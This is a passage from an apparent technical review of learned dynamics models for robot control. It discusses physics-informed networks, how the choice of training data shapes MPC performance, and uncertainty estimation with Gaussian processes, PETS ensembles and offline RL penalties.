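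Without friction, the energy-conserving network did as well as the study's best model. At 5% of the real friction, it had already lost its whole advantage over a plain network, although friction was then only an estimated 1/50,000 as strong as gravity. At full friction, it lasted 1.6 seconds, against 3.3 for the plain network, so wrongly assuming that energy is conserved was worse than not assuming it. The double pendulum is chaotic, which makes this an unusually severe test.

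A network can be added to model the missing forces, but a flexible one can fit the data by itself, with V = 0 and a constant mass matrix. The model then extrapolates like a plain network even though it keeps the form of a physical equation. Seabourne and Cicirello prevent this by writing the extra force as −D(q, q′) q′, where D is a learned matrix that makes the force always oppose the motion. This force is zero at rest, so it cannot represent gravity, and it cannot add energy to a simulated rollout.

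At full friction, the restricted-force model lasted 4.2 seconds, against 3.9 for an unrestricted force network. The gaps were also small on the real pendulum, with five recordings of 11.7 seconds each. The restricted-force model lasted 1.75 seconds, the unrestricted one 1.64, the energy-conserving network 1.51 and the plain network 1.48. A few of the plain network's predictions became unstable, but none of the restricted model's did. The restricted model had the milder fault of tending to overestimate friction where data were sparse.

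They then predicted the joint torques of a six-joint industrial robot from 73 minutes of recorded motion. The restricted model explained 88.8% of the variation, about the same as a plain network (88.1%). The unrestricted force network reached 74.4%, a linear model 62.0% and the energy-conserving network 57.5%. The test movements resembled the training ones, so these results are weak evidence about extrapolation, but they show how much of a real robot's torque goes into effects that frictionless mechanics leaves out.

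The same robot shows which part resists a short formula. Seabourne and Cicirello used sparse regression to replace the learned mass matrix and potential energy with polynomials, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points. When they also replaced the friction network with a two-term formula, it fell by 7.3 points. (Polynomials suited the robot's limited range of movement. They do not repeat after a full turn, so they would fail for a pole.)

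Friction matters most where control needs small forces. If dry friction on the cart's track resists any push below 1 newton, the 0.94 newtons that should hold the pole 5 degrees from upright will not move the cart, and the pole will fall. A model with no friction term predicts that the push will catch the pole, however precisely the data determine its three coefficients.

### Known physics with a learned correction

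Engineers can also keep the equations they trust and learn only the rest. The simplest residual models, such as those of Mehta and colleagues and of Gandhi and colleagues, add a learned correction to the known equation's prediction.

Djeumou and colleagues modelled a six-rotor drone with the standard equations of rigid-body motion and learned the unknown parts of those equations. They learned the mass, the inertia and the thrust that each motor command produces, and used neural networks for the remaining aerodynamic forces and torques. They trained on 203 seconds of manual flight with a top speed of 2.7 metres per second and a maximum tilt of 23 degrees.

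With MPC, the drone then followed a figure-eight at speeds up to 3.6 metres per second and tilts up to 32 degrees, with a typical position error of 15 centimetres. Djeumou and colleagues call this nearly twice the training maximum, but by their figures the speed was about a third higher and the tilt about two fifths higher. This is still one of the clearer cases of MPC working on real hardware beyond the model's training data.

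The design explains part of the success. The correction networks receive only the drone's velocity and rotation rate, and the model handles tilt through exact geometry. A tilt of 32 degrees therefore requires no extrapolation from the networks, which have to extrapolate only in speed. The flights did not include a plain network for comparison, so they do not show how much the structure contributed. In predictions one second ahead, the model did better than one that fitted the unknown parts with polynomials.

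### Testing under a different controller

Agudelo-España and colleagues built their real-robot dataset to measure extrapolation directly. The three-joint arm is simple enough that models easily reach a low held-out error, so the difficulty lies in generalizing to another controller. They defined four controllers for each of two kinds of smooth excitation and recorded 50 runs of 14 seconds with each controller, taking 1,000 measurements per second. They also replayed the measured torques from every recording in a simulator.

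All the models were trained on slow sines in the left part of the arm's range, then tested on new runs of the same kind and on three harder sets: faster sines, the full range, and both together. They predicted 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps ahead, some from only the latest measurement and others from the last ten.

| Test data | Best average rank | Rigid-body identification |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of controller | Neural networks | Perfect in simulation, very poor on the robot |
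| Different controllers | Linear model with a history of ten measurements | Perfect in simulation, very poor on the robot |

Neural networks and Gaussian processes generally ranked worse on data from different controllers than on data like their training data, while linear models and a version of the equation-learning network ranked better. The linear model contains no sines of angles, so its better ranking cannot be due to an accurate representation of the mechanics. Agudelo-España and colleagues suggest that regularisation, which limits a model's flexibility, matters even more when the controller changes than on ordinary held-out data. These are average ranks, so they do not show how large the differences were.

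The rigid-body models started from the arm's known geometry, with masses taken from the design files or fitted to the data. Their perfect score in simulation is unsurprising because the simulator uses the same equations. Agudelo-España and colleagues attribute the models' errors on the real robot to effects such as nonlinear motor behaviour. These models also had to simulate forward step by step, while the others predicted the final step directly, and the rigid-body models' disadvantage grew with the horizon.

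System identification therefore extrapolated well on Lutter and Peters' arm and badly on this one, but the tasks differed as well as the machines. In the tracking test, feedback continually corrected the torque errors, while here nothing corrected errors during the prediction. An MPC planner also depends on uncorrected predictions.

### Contact and larger robots

When a foot lands or a gripper closes, forces appear within milliseconds, and a smooth energy function cannot describe them. Lutter and Peters found only two attempts to add contact to networks that learn such functions. One handled elastic collisions of simple shapes such as circles and used training data that marked when contact occurred. The other used a collision simulator and learned only constants such as friction and bounciness. It needed the exact shapes of the bodies and how they connect, and an engineer who has that information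 can usually write down the equations and fit them directly. Black-box models need neither contact labels nor a description of the bodies, and Lutter and Peters note that they have been good enough for MPC on complex tasks.

More recent work has added friction and actuator terms more often than contact terms. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) reviews Lagrangian networks that include several friction laws, motor inertia, hydraulic actuators and gear backlash. It also describes a 2025 Lagrangian model for robot arms that was trained only in simulation, estimated the properties of the current load during operation, and was used as the model in MPC. Most tests are still on machines with few joints, and work on legged robots is only beginning.

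## How the choice of training data limits control quality

When the right equations are unknown, as with most contact between bodies, the model has to learn whatever it lacks from the training data. Lambert and colleagues found that more data of the same kind helped little, so who or what drives the machine during recording matters a great deal. The driver can be a random number generator, the controller under development, a program that searches for the model's errors, a skilled controller or a person at a keyboard.

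### Random actions and new paths

Training data from random actions is sometimes enough for a robot to follow new paths. Nagabandi and colleagues trained one model for each robot on random actions alone, then had a swimmer, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant follow paths specified only at run time, as a series of points. The tasks included curved paths and U-turns, which were far more complex than anything in the training data. The scoring rule rewarded progress along the path and penalised distance from it, and the planner had to work out the limb movements.

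Every recording began near a standard pose, with tiny random changes to the positions and velocities. These starts did not explore enough of the state space for the swimmer's path-following model, so Nagabandi and colleagues had to draw the swimmer's starting heading from the full circle.

The reason is probably the same as for the pole's angle. Joint torques that move a north-facing swimmer north move a south-facing one south. The physics is the same in both cases, but a plain network doesn't have this symmetry built in, so a network trained only on north-facing swimmers must extrapolate as soon as the path turns back.

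Randomising the swimmer's starting heading adds states to the training data, as releasing a pole from many angles does, but it works better. A pole released near the top soon falls away from it, whereas nothing turns a south-facing swimmer back north. Once the recordings covered all headings, random torques apparently reached every other state needed to follow a path. Random pushes are not enough for a swing-up, because they hardly ever raise the pole above the horizontal.

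### Data aggregation

Fast running is also hard to reach with random torques. For the task of moving forward as fast as possible, Nagabandi and colleagues therefore used data aggregation with the swimmer, the half-cheetah and the hopper:

1. Record some runs with random actions.
2. Train the model on them.
3. Let MPC with this model drive the robot on the actual task, and store everything that happens in a second dataset.
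4. Continue training the same network, from its current weights, on both datasets.
5. Go back to step 3.

For the half-cheetah, they began with ten random runs of 1,000 steps and went through seven rounds, each of which added nine runs.

The loop works because the controller runs into the model's errors and records them. Take the one-variable system from earlier, whose true rule is next x = 1.1x + u, and a model with the wrong sign for the action, next x = 1.0x − 0.8u. At x = 1, the controller applies u = 1.25 because the model predicts x = 0, but x becomes 2.35. If the engineer keeps the 1.0 and refits the action's coefficient to this single step, it changes from −0.8 to +1.08. The controller now applies u = −0.93x, which shrinks x to 17% of its size at every step. The two steps together determine both coefficients, because the controller responded differently to x in each round. (Without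 noise, they come out as exactly 1.1 and 1.)

Retraining the model on data the controller collects does not correct every error, because the controller never tries a good plan that the model wrongly predicts will do badly. The benefit also depends on how the controller plans. Agrawal and colleagues found that the same retraining loop helped gradient-based planning in only one of the three tasks they tried.

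Nagabandi and colleagues also weighted the two datasets, drawing 10% of each training batch from the random data and 90% from the controller data. After the first round on the half-cheetah, there were 10,000 random examples and 9,000 controller examples, so each controller example counted ten times as much as a random one. By the end of the seventh round, there were 63,000 controller examples, and each counted 1.4 times as much as a random one. The fixed split therefore matters most in the early rounds, when controller data are scarce. Training mostly on controller data gave significantly better performance on the swimmer and the half-cheetah.

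They then varied the number of random runs at the start. Controllers that started with more runs performed better at first, but those that started with few caught up and also reached a high final level. The fixed split helps explain this, because random data fill a tenth of each batch whether there are ten runs or a hundred, so extra runs only make that tenth more varied. The random data mainly need to produce a first model good enough to get the robot moving towards the task.

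### Five sources of data on ten new tasks

Nagabandi and colleagues compared random data with the controller's own. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, compared five sources on the same tasks. They first trained a large network to predict video from camera images and actions, using recordings of 200 simulated tasks that range from robot arms to arcade games. They then continued its training with 50 recordings from each of ten new tasks, plus the same number from ten old ones, and changed only the source of the recordings:

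- "no-op" data, in which every action is zero
- uniformly random actions
- skilled controllers trained for each task
- people who played with the simulation through a keyboard, without trying to complete the task
- curiosity-driven collection

Curiosity-driven collection uses the model to find where its own predictions are likely to be poor. The planner simulates many action sequences, as in ordinary MPC, but selects the one for which an internal signal suggests the largest prediction error. It executes 16 steps, records the true outcome and plans again. This deliberately steers the planner into the model's errors, which model exploitation does unintentionally.

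Hansen and Wang measured control by planning with CEM over 32 steps and scaling the scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They measured prediction by comparing the model's video with one that repeats the last real image. The table gives the model's advantage over the repeated image in decibels. An advantage of 3 decibels means half the squared error, and a negative number means the repeated image is the better prediction.

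| Data added for the new tasks | Prediction, tested on expert recordings | Prediction, tested on human play | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| No-op | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | +2.7 | +3.4 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.6 | +3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.2 | +5.6 | 0.362 |
| All five | +3.4 | +4.6 | 0.390 |

Random actions without any planning scored 0.118.

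Random data improved average prediction quality from −12.5 to +2.7 decibels, but the control score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score comes from three test runs on each of ten tasks, so a difference of 0.05 could be chance. It is much harder to dismiss the lack of any control gain from such a large improvement in prediction, when expert data scored 0.362 with almost the same average prediction quality.

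Part of the explanation is that most of the gain came from retraining the part of the network that compresses images, rather than the part that predicts how the compressed images change. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the predictor on random data, prediction improved by just over one decibel. The rest of the gain came after they also retrained the compressor, so it mostly reflects the model learning what the new tasks look like rather than how things move in them.

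Hansen and Wang give two reasons: a random policy does not guarantee broad coverage of states and actions, and a task needs accuracy only in the narrow region that leads to its goal. The table supports the second reason. On human play, the model trained on random data predicts better than the one trained on expert data. On expert recordings, which pass through the region that matters for the task, the order reverses, and the models' ranking in prediction nearly matches their ranking in control. The exception is the model trained on curiosity-driven data, which ranks second in prediction but only fourth in control.

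The planner may also have performed poorly for reasons unrelated to image prediction. It tried only 32 sequences in each of three rounds, and such a short search depends heavily on its starting point. Each search started from the actions of a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Before the extra training, the model predicted the new tasks far less accurately than a frozen image does, so the imitation policy probably accounted for much of its score of 0.276. If the extra training also updated that policy, random or no-op data would not have taught it useful actions.

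The results on the ten old tasks are some evidence against this. The control score rose from 0.256 to 0.286 with random data and to 0.316 with no-op data, even though these data would have harmed the imitation policy in the same way. But the model had already trained on 260 recordings of each old task, many of them by skilled controllers, so it did not need the new data to learn how to reach the goal. Combining all five sources gave 0.308 on these tasks, less than the 0.384 from human play alone, which suggests that differences of several hundredths mean little.

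Curiosity-driven data reached 90% of the expert score on the new tasks without needing an expert. That makes it attractive when no skilled controller exists yet, as is usually the case for an engineer trying to build one. However, this result started from a model already trained on 200 tasks. A model trained on a few random pushes of a hanging pole would be much worse at identifying where its own predictions are wrong.

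### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

A recording can contain every state and every action a task needs but lack some of the necessary state-action pairs. For example, a recording of many expert cart-pole swing-ups might cover all pole angles and the full range of forces. But if the expert always pushes the cart in the direction that adds energy when the pole swings through the bottom from left to right, the recording has no examples of the opposite push in that state.

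*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained only on existing expert recordings from four simulated tasks by giving the planner eight new goals in the same simulators. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, while in the new task Avoid-T the agent has to move to a corner without touching the block. The researchers checked that each variable in the new tasks, taken on its own, stayed within the range and the well-populated regions of the training data, but the variables occurred together in different combinations.

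They also trained models that received the true state, to separate errors in predicting motion from errors in reading camera images. The table shows how often CEM planning succeeded with one of these models, a transformer.

| Original task | Success (%) | New task | Contact needed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 100 | Follow a triangular route | No | 100 |
| Push-T | 93 | Avoid the block | No | 100 |
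| | | Place the block across the target | Yes | 71 |
| | | Push the block away from the target | Yes | 81 |
| Insert a peg | 74 | Move around the box without touching the peg | No | 92 |
| | | Pull the peg out | Yes | 17 |
| Move a cube | 30 | Move the gripper only | No | 95 |
| | | Grasp the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 19 |

The models handled every new combination that involved no contact, but success fell whenever there was contact, most sharply when the task changed from inserting a peg to pulling one out.

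The success rates alone don't prove that missing combinations caused the failures, since a new task may be harder or easier than the original. Moving a gripper through the air, for example, is surely easier than moving a cube. Prediction error is better evidence, and it rose sharply in the tasks with contact. Over 25 steps, it was 34 times as high for pulling out the peg as for inserting it, and 159 times as high for placing the block across the target as for Push-T. These ratios are so large partly because the errors on the original tasks were tiny. Error also rose 32-fold for moving the gripper without the cube, but the planner still succeeded, presumably because many paths through empty space lead to the same place.

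Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the effect of an action depends on the state. In free space, the next state is roughly a function of the state plus a function of the action. A model can learn both functions from the recorded state-action pairs and add them to predict the next state for any other pair. During contact, the same hand movement may shift a block, turn it or miss it, depending on where the block lies, so the training data needs to include the action in that kind of state.

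By this standard the cart-pole is a difficult system even though the pole never hits anything, because the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle. A model trained only on pushes while the pole hangs down and on falls from upright without pushes has no data on how pushes affect the pole when it is upright.

Nam and colleagues argue that covering every combination of state and action values is neither realistic nor necessary. The data only need to cover the combinations of variables that jointly determine each part of the next state, provided the model has learned which variables those are. The cart-pole, for example, has a five-dimensional state-action space, so ten levels per dimension give 100,000 combinations. But the pole's angular acceleration depends only on its angle, its angular velocity and the force, which give 1,000. An engineer can get this reduction by leaving the cart's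 position and velocity out of the inputs for that prediction. A network that receives all five variables has to learn from the data that two are irrelevant, and it may fail to do so if the cart is always on the left when the pole is up.

### Models that ignore the action

The extreme case of missing combinations is a recording in which each state occurs with only one action. If the expert always applies the action π(s) in state s, then a model can fit the data perfectly by predicting

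f(s, a) = the true next state after s and π(s)

for every action a. This model has learned what usually happens next, and it does not use the action at all. Nam and colleagues point out that its training error is zero, and so is its error on new recordings of the same expert.

The earlier example of a feedback controller that always applied u = −x included such a model, next x = 0.5x. This model predicts that x halves at every step whatever the planner does. If the cost includes a small penalty on effort, the best plan according to the model is to do nothing. The real x changes only when the controller acts, so it stays constant.

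Real recordings are less extreme, but the tendency is measurable. Nam and colleagues took states from the training data, replaced the recorded action with each of several others, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. In Push-T, where the expert usually heads straight for the block, the model responded less to the action in regions where that habit was strong. They found similar dips in the other three tasks. These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, since a weak response can be correct when an action really does make little difference.

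Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, simulated a vehicle whose true response to steering is known. It drives around an obstacle at constant speed, and the controller only steers. The training data come from expert and random steering, but the researchers kept only the runs without a collision. By a simple count of states, these data cover the region near the obstacle best. But only a few steering commands avoid a crash there, and the discarded runs contained the others. Steering changes the vehicle's heading equally strongly everywhere, but the trained model underestimated its effect near the obstacle, and the error grew as the steering moved further from the recorded commands.

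Discarding failures from training data is common, and often unavoidable on real machines, but it removes the actions whose consequences a controller most needs to predict. A vehicle model trained this way can predict a safe path for a command that would steer the vehicle into an obstacle. The problem is hard to spot because the predicted states look like ordinary training data. Yu and colleagues found that several standard methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs missed it.

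Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss. It measures how strongly the prediction changes with the action and adds a penalty when that falls below a chosen minimum g:

penalty = max(0, g − ‖∂f/∂a‖²)

The penalty applies only where training data are dense, since forcing a strong response elsewhere could amplify errors. In the obstacle task, the penalty brought the predicted effect of steering closer to the true one. The researchers then let a random driver steer and used a filter to replace commands it classified as unfamiliar. With a filter based on distance to the training data, the share of runs without a collision rose from 60% to 80%.

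The term guarantees that the action has some effect but, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, not that the effect has the right size or direction. In a model of the hanging pole, it would not correct the reversed effect of a push at the top, because the model already responds strongly to the push, only in the wrong direction.

Another approach trains the model to infer the action taken between two consecutive states, so that it cannot discard the action's effect. Nam and colleagues tested one such model among five that plan from camera images. Its success rate stayed at 85% on Avoid-T, while that of another model with nearly the same design fell from 85% to 27%. But its success rate fell from 85% to 32% when it had to place the block across the target. Yu and colleagues also report that this kind of training did not remove the weak response in their obstacle task.

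### Varying the actions during recording

Varying the actions while recording is more direct. Take the one-metre pole balancing near upright, where θ″ ≈ 10.79θ − F, with the noise of 0.5 rad/s² assumed before. If the force follows exactly from the state, the recording is not persistently exciting, and the engineer cannot determine the effect of a push from it. If the engineer adds a random force with a standard deviation of 1 newton, 25 samples, or half a second of balancing, are enough to estimate the effect to within about 10%. With a random force of 0.1 newtons, the same precision takes 2,500 samples, or 50 seconds. The added force can therefore be small compared with the 10-newton limit and still be informative, as long as the pole stays up.

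Hansen and Wang built variation of this kind into the recordings for their 200 original tasks. They took skilled controllers and randomly scaled, reversed or zeroed their actions, or repeated the previous action. They also added noise and often switched between behaviours within a run, so that noise carried the system into an unusual state and the skilled controller then brought it back.

Sometimes a dataset holds the right examples in the wrong proportions. In Hansen and Wang's original data, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all images, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. The researchers continued training with examples drawn equally from each task instead of in proportion to recording length. They measured how much the model relied on the action by swapping actions between examples and checking how much the prediction error grew. This measure rose by 0.27, from an average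 of about 1.6, when the part of the network that predicts motion trained on the even mix. When only the image compressor trained on that mix, the measure rose by 0.02.

### Wider data without better control

The model trained on the data with the widest coverage does not always give the best controller. *From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found this in a study of tokamaks, machines that confine hot plasma with magnetic fields. The researchers used a detailed physics simulator to record four datasets of up to 5,000 runs each, with the same controller and the same added noise throughout. The datasets differed in whether the plasma's physical parameters varied between runs and whether the target for the plasma current changed during a run.

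Held-out error can be misleading when the held-out runs are of the same kind as the training data. When the narrowest dataset grew from 500 to 5,000 runs, the model's error on new runs of the same kind fell from 0.345 to 0.135, but its average error under the three other conditions rose from 0.960 to 1.060.

The researchers then trained a controller by trial and error inside each model and tested it in the physics simulator on six runs of 400 steps.

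| What varied in the data | Prediction error, all four conditions | Runs completed | Average share of the run reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% |
| Physical parameters | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% |
| Current target | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% |

The model trained on the widest range of data had by far the lowest error, but its controller completed no more runs than two of the others, and its runs ended earlier on average than theirs.

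The ranking of the controllers is weak evidence. The low average for the widest data comes from a single run that ended at step 173, whereas the one failure of the controller in the second row came at step 377. Shi and colleagues trained only one controller per model and ran each test once, so another random start might change the ranking. The models also differed in more than their data, because those trained on varied physics received the physical parameters as inputs. The datasets held different amounts of information even with the same number of runs, since 5,000 varied runs contain more than 5,000 similar ones. The study did not use MPC, and it tested the controllers only in simulation. Its evidence is stronger on the effect of adding more data to the narrow dataset, where the design stayed the same, than on which kind of variety a controller needs.

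A skilled policy can also become too consistent to be a good source of training data. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations of a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, and saved copies during training. In their simulated tasks, early copies produced more varied actions than later ones. For the real robot, they trained two video-prediction models on the demonstrations plus 200 runs by the policy. The runs came from an early copy (46 passes through the data) for one model and from the final copy (200 passes) for the other.

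The model trained with the early runs predicted new recordings with roughly a fifth less squared error (1.1 decibels). The advantage was the same when the model continued from its own first predictions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the early policy's wider range of behaviour helps the model.

But the early policy also had a success rate 10 percentage points higher, which may instead explain why its runs were more useful. The test recordings came from copies of the policy saved between the early and later ones, and the comparison used only one pair of models. Sun and colleagues measured only prediction, and Hansen and Wang's experiment with random data shows that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to control.

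### The region the controller passes through

Random data led to better control than skilled data in the cart-pole experiment by Djeumou and colleagues, but to clearly worse control in Hansen and Wang's experiment. Both results make sense if a controller needs data from the states it will pass through, with varied actions in those states. The skilled cart-pole recordings lacked varied actions. On Hansen and Wang's new tasks, random actions seldom got near the goal, and the skilled recordings supplied the missing states to a model that had already seen varied actions in 200 other tasks. Human play data had some of the needed states and some variety in actions. After training on it, the model's predictions depended more on the action than after training on expert or random data, and its control score equalled the expert's.

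For the swing-up, the training data should cover states near the path the pole takes to the top, on both sides of the circle, and the slower swings that lead up to it. If the cart moves at constant speed, a one-metre pole that just reaches the top passes the bottom at 6.3 radians per second, the horizontal at 4.4 and 45 degrees above the horizontal at 2.4. The data don't need to include a pole spinning through the top at ten radians per second unless the controller tends to overshoot. At each state they cover, the data should include pushes in both directions, especially above the horizontal, where the effect of a push on the pole's rotation is reversed.

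Pushes in both directions matter because a planner must also predict the outcomes of the plans it rejects. An expert's recording shows what happens after the correct push at the top. The planner can predict that the opposite push is worse only if its model was trained on some wrong pushes or uses the correct equation.

For a more complicated machine, an engineer rarely knows in advance which region of state space the controller will visit, because the region depends on the controller, and the controller depends on the model. Data aggregation gets around this by running each controller and collecting data where it goes. The early controllers therefore have to make their mistakes on the real system. This is harmless when a pole swings past the top, but it can cause damage when a vehicle has to hit the obstacle to provide data on what steering does.

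## Estimating uncertainty and keeping plans near the data

Some of the plans a controller considers will leave the region covered by the training data, no matter how carefully the data are collected. An ordinary network's output does not indicate that its predictions there are guesses. If the model also estimates its own uncertainty, the planner can discount those plans or avoid them.

### Noise and ignorance

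A prediction can be uncertain because the system is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the data do not determine the model (epistemic uncertainty). In the running example, noise makes each measured acceleration of the hanging pole wrong by about 0.5 rad/s², and recording more swings does not reduce this error. Near the top, the uncertainty is epistemic because formulas that fit the same small swings disagree there, and a single measurement would show which is right.

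The difference between system noise and uncertainty from limited data also matters for data collection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, the paper that introduced PETS, warns that an algorithm that cannot distinguish them may seek out noisy states, where more data would not reduce the uncertainty.

A Gaussian process estimates ignorance directly. In the notation used earlier, the variance of its prediction at a new state-action pair z* is

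K(z*, z*) − K(z*, Z) [K(Z, Z) + σ²I]⁻¹ K(Z, z*)

The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is the reduction due to the data. A single noise-free measurement whose similarity to z* is r removes a fraction r² of the variance. A similarity of 0.95 therefore leaves about 10% of the variance, and a similarity of 0.03 leaves 99.9%. The recorded outputs Y do not appear in the formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends only on where the measurements lie. If the fitted length scale is too long, the predicted variance will be too low far from the data.

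A probabilistic network estimates noise. It outputs a mean μ and a variance v, and for a single output the training loss is

(observed value − μ)² / v + log v

For an error of size e, this is smallest when v = e², so the network learns how large its errors typically are around each recorded point. Away from the data, nothing in the loss constrains v. The PETS researchers saw v collapse to zero or grow towards infinity there, and fixed this by keeping it between the lowest and highest values found in training. With that fix, the predicted uncertainty at the top of the swing cannot exceed that at the noisiest recorded point.

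PETS trains an ensemble of five neural networks to estimate uncertainty from lack of data. Each network trains on its own random sample of the recorded data, drawn with replacement, so each misses about 37% of the examples. All five fit the region the data covers, and PETS uses their disagreement elsewhere as the measure of this uncertainty.

### PILCO

*PILCO* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) uses a Gaussian process to carry uncertainty through long predictions. It tunes the parameters of a control policy to lower the predicted cost, rather than planning online. It then tries the policy on the real system, adds the recording to the data and repeats.

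PILCO describes each simulated state by a normal distribution instead of a single point. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) explains how PILCO moves this distribution forward with an approximation called moment matching. Passing a normal distribution through a nonlinear model gives a distribution that is no longer normal, so PILCO replaces the result with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance before predicting the next step.

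PILCO learned to swing up a real cart-pole in a handful of trials, with 17.5 seconds of motion in total. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) lists a 0.7 kg cart, a 0.325 kg pendulum, and a force limit of 10 newtons. Sahoo and colleagues recorded 40 seconds of motion for their simulated cart-pole, more than twice as much, but their data came from random pushes, while PILCO's came from its own attempts at the task.

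Moment matching can badly misrepresent the predicted motion of a pole near upright. Suppose the model's predictions leave it uncertain which way the pole will fall, so half of the rollouts end 40 degrees to the left and half 40 degrees to the right. The normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at upright, where none of the rollouts end.

Course slides from the University of Toronto (2016) list two more weaknesses of PILCO. If the cost is low only very close to the target and the predicted states never get there, the gradient is zero and learning stalls. PILCO also treats uncertainty about the dynamics as independent noise at every step. But a model that overestimates the effect of a push does so every time, and such systematic errors add up much faster than independent ones.

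### PETS

PETS also accounts for model uncertainty, but without the Gaussian process or the normal distribution over states. For every candidate action sequence, the planner simulates 20 rollouts, called particles, from the measured state. At each step, a particle draws its next state from the distribution that one of the five networks predicts. The planner averages the reward over the particles, and CEM searches for the sequence with the highest average.

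The researchers tried two ways of assigning networks to particles. In the first, each particle gets a newly chosen network at every step, which has the same fault as PILCO's independent noise. In the second, each particle keeps one network for the whole rollout, so a network that overestimates the effect of a push does so at every step. The second method also separates the two kinds of uncertainty: the spread among particles that share a network comes from noise, and the spread between the networks' averages comes from ignorance of the true dynamics.

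PETS starts with one trial of random actions and retrains after every trial. On cart-pole swing-up, it matched the data efficiency of an earlier Bayesian network that needed 2,000 time steps (40 seconds at PETS's step length). A Gaussian process with moment matching did slightly better, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, and the researchers could not run it on their three larger tasks. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as PPO, both of which learn by trial and error without a dynamics model.

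The researchers then compared versions of the method with different components. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart-pole, and single deterministic networks did worst overall. The cart-pole is therefore weak evidence for the ensemble design, perhaps because a few trials are enough to cover such a small system. Changing how uncertainty was propagated through the rollout made little difference.

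Modeling uncertainty also made performance less sensitive to the length of the planning horizon. On the half-cheetah, deterministic models did poorly when the horizon was too long. With PETS, the particles drift apart late in the rollout, so the average reward at those steps depends less on the plan and has less influence on which plan the controller chooses.

### What averaging does to a plan's rank

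Suppose five networks score two plans, and a higher score is better:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 90 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 26 |
| Plan B | 55 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 52 | 55 |

A planner using only network 1 would choose plan A. Averaging over all five networks puts plan B well ahead, because the other four don't have the error that makes A look good.

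Averaging can still fail if scores have no upper bound. If network 1 gave plan A 300 points, plan A's average score would be 68 and the planner would choose it. Subtracting one standard deviation of the five scores from the average would prevent this, giving plan A about −48 and plan B about 51.

Averaging the networks' predictions reduces model exploitation only to the extent that their errors differ. If a planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans, and the errors in a single model's scores are independent with standard deviation s, the model overestimates the chosen plan by about 3.2s. Averaging five networks with independent errors lowers this to 1.4s. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate is still about 3.0s.

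Lutter and colleagues measured the gain from ensembles on four tasks, averaging the reward over the members without penalizing disagreement. With deterministic networks, the ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-a-cup task. On the other three tasks it added at most about 20%, which made little visible difference to the controller's performance. Ensembling helped stochastic networks more, except on the cart-pole. Using more than five members added almost nothing, and a single network never failed completely.

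These gains may be overstated, since five networks take five times the computation of one and Lutter and colleagues did not give the single network the same amount. Their data also included skilled behaviour, so the test gives little evidence about plans far from the data. Disagreement between the networks rose in sensible places, such as when the walker's feet touched the floor. But the ensembles did not stop the planner from exploiting model errors. The ball passing through the cup and the floating humanoid both occurred in plans made with ensembles.

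They also found that adding a little noise to the training inputs helps. A model that receives the sine and cosine of an angle has seen only pairs on the unit circle, but its own predictions gradually leave the circle, where the planner can exploit its errors. The noise teaches the model to return from these impossible states. Stochastic networks needed this noise to solve the ball-in-a-cup task, while deterministic networks trained on several steps at once did not. Too much noise lowered the reward sharply.

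### Penalties for leaving the data

A planner can also pay a price for uncertainty. *MOPO* (2020) trains a policy inside a model learned from a fixed dataset, and replaces the reward r in every simulated step with

r − λ · u(s, a)

where u is the estimated model error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that the original experiments took u from the largest noise that any network in the ensemble predicted. That is an odd choice for measuring ignorance, given how arbitrary predicted noise can be away from the data, and later work tried other estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains policies for real robots with a penalty of this kind.

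*MOReL* (2020) instead classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. In practice, according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair counts as unknown if the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. Any simulated rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, which it can never leave, and receives a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout there with no further reward, which is a strong enough deterrent when the forgone rewards are large.

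Both designs train policies, but the same terms can be added to an MPC planner's score, where they can prevent a swing-up. Suppose the data cover only swings near the bottom, and the planner looks 125 steps ahead. A swing-up spends 40 steps in covered states, 25 steps rising through uncovered ones and 60 steps upright, also uncovered. Each upright step earns 1 and all other steps earn 0. With a penalty of p for each uncovered step, the swing-up scores 60 − 85p, while hanging still scores 0. If p is above about 0.7, the planner leaves the pole hanging. If p is 1 or more, a longer horizon doesn't help, because each upright step scores zero or less after the penalty. With MOReL's rule, the rollout ends in HALT before the pole is upright, so any negative reward for HALT keeps the pole down.

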